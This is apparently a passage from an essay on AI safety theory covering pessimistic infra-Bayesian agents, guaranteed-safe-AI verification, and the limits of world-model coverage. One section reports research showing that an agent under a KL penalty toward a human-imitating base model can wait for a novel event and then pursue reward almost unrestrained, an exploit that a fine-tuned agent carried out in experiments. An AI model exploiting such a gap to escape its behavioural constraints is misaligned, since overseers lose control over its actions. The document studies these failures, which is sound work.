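| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 610 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When the agent's probability was badly wrong, hedging protected the agent as well as a correct probability would have. But in mostly safe worlds, hedging gave the agent a median regret about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

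However, the trap was in the agent's set of models, so the experiment doesn't test how the agent handles a hazard that none of its models contain. A direct test would remove the risky worlds from the set, keep them in the environment, and compare the hedging agent with an ordinary one that lacks the same models. The hedging agent might do better, as robust agents did when researchers changed familiar properties of a simulated robot, or worse, as hardened image classifiers did in fog.

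Another of the team's tests suggests how a hedging agent could be exposed to events outside its uncertainty set. The first arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first arm gives rewards more often, and Aryal and colleagues rightly defend this, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. But if the second arm broke and never gave a reward again, which the stated range excludes, the same fixed rule would have the agent keep pulling it forever.

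### Guarantees that depend on a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for certifying an AI system before people rely on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines the approach as requiring a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

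Under the proposal, the world model should cover all the future effects of the system and its environment that matter for the specification, so that hazards aren't missed. Where feasible, it should overapproximate these effects, which means allowing everything the real world might do and some things it would not. The model doesn't have to be complete. A model for the courier could ignore the parcel's colour, but it would have to allow for any state of the bridge.

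If the condition holds, the real world lies inside the set and the argument for exposure no longer applies. But the verifier proves a statement about the world model, so it can't prove that the condition holds. Engineers have to establish that by other means, just as they have to justify the weights in H-infinity control. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, and the engineers are 99 percent sure that the model covers everything relevant. The overall chance of a violation could still be slightly more than 1 percent. Lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would barely change this figure, but raising confidence in the model to 99.9 percent would cut it to about 0.1 percent.

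Overapproximation also has a drawback, because the more the model allows, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. In the extreme case, the catch-all, the verifier may approve no actions, not even shutting the system down.

### An action that is safe in fact

The argument for caution ends with the agent avoiding the dangerous action, but the agent always takes some other action instead. Gelb illustrates this with a betting game that has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, a player who predicts both the answers and the opponent's bets, chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

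Bob, a Bayesian, expects to be right half the time and gain 5 cents per bet on average. But Omega asks a question he gets wrong whenever there is one, and he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet has an expected loss under some model in her set, so she refuses to play and loses nothing.

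Ingrid's caution works because refusing actually costs nothing. If Omega charged her a dollar for each refusal and none of her models included the charge, she would still refuse, because she would still calculate the worst-case value of refusing as zero. She would then lose more than twice as much as Bob.

For some systems, no passive action is safe. The X-29 would have gone out of control within moments if its flight computer had stopped to wait for advice. When the aircraft was at its most unstable, an error in pitch would have grown to more than 300 times its size in the one second a mentor might take to reply. Asking a mentor is a safe default only if the mentor responds in time and knows what to do.

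A less demanding default might be to stay close to what a trusted human would do. Developers have trained language models to earn reward with a relative-entropy penalty for straying from a base model that predicts human text. This penalty applies to the agent's behaviour, whereas the one in the courier example applies to models of the world. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing behaviour in this way can fail in unfamiliar situations.

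The base model in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian imitator. After an unprecedented event, it has no record of what the human would do, so it must assign some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including simple ones that the human would never choose. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in 1,000, the agent can follow that plan for a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however much harm it does. The agent can therefore wait for an event that is new and easy to describe, and then pursue reward almost without restraint. For a given event, the bound on the penalty doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen.

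The proof is similar to the one for the pessimistic agent. Both use models that fit the past perfectly but depart from it once a new event occurs. Such a model in the pessimist's set predicts disaster and makes the agent cautious, but one in the imitator predicts strange human behaviour and loosens the constraint. Allowing for unknown possibilities therefore makes an agent cautious only when it plans for the worst of them.

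Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The base model still gives simple behaviour some probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which again depends on someone being there to answer. They could not test it because the ideal version requires too much computation.

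### How many worlds can an agent consider?

Computation limits the pessimistic agent even more severely. The planning procedure that Cohen and Hutter describe considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. Suppose there are only two of each, and a reward loses 10 percent of its value for every step the agent waits. To estimate values to within 1 percent, the agent must look 44 steps ahead. That makes about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences, and the agent must evaluate them under every model in its set.

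Aryal and colleagues keep their agent's computation manageable by using tiny problems and storing only the extreme points of each set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. They say that scaling the method to large sets of hypotheses remains an open problem. Appel and Kosoy's improved bounds also come from an algorithm that isn't computationally efficient.

A practical agent will have to discard most of the models that an ideal one would consider, and it will probably discard the gloomy twins first. A gloomy twin takes longer to describe than the ordinary model it copies and predicts the data no better until the disaster, so any procedure that keeps the simplest models that fit the data would delete the twins first. The agent would then perform just as well on familiar tasks but lose the models that made it cautious about new ones.
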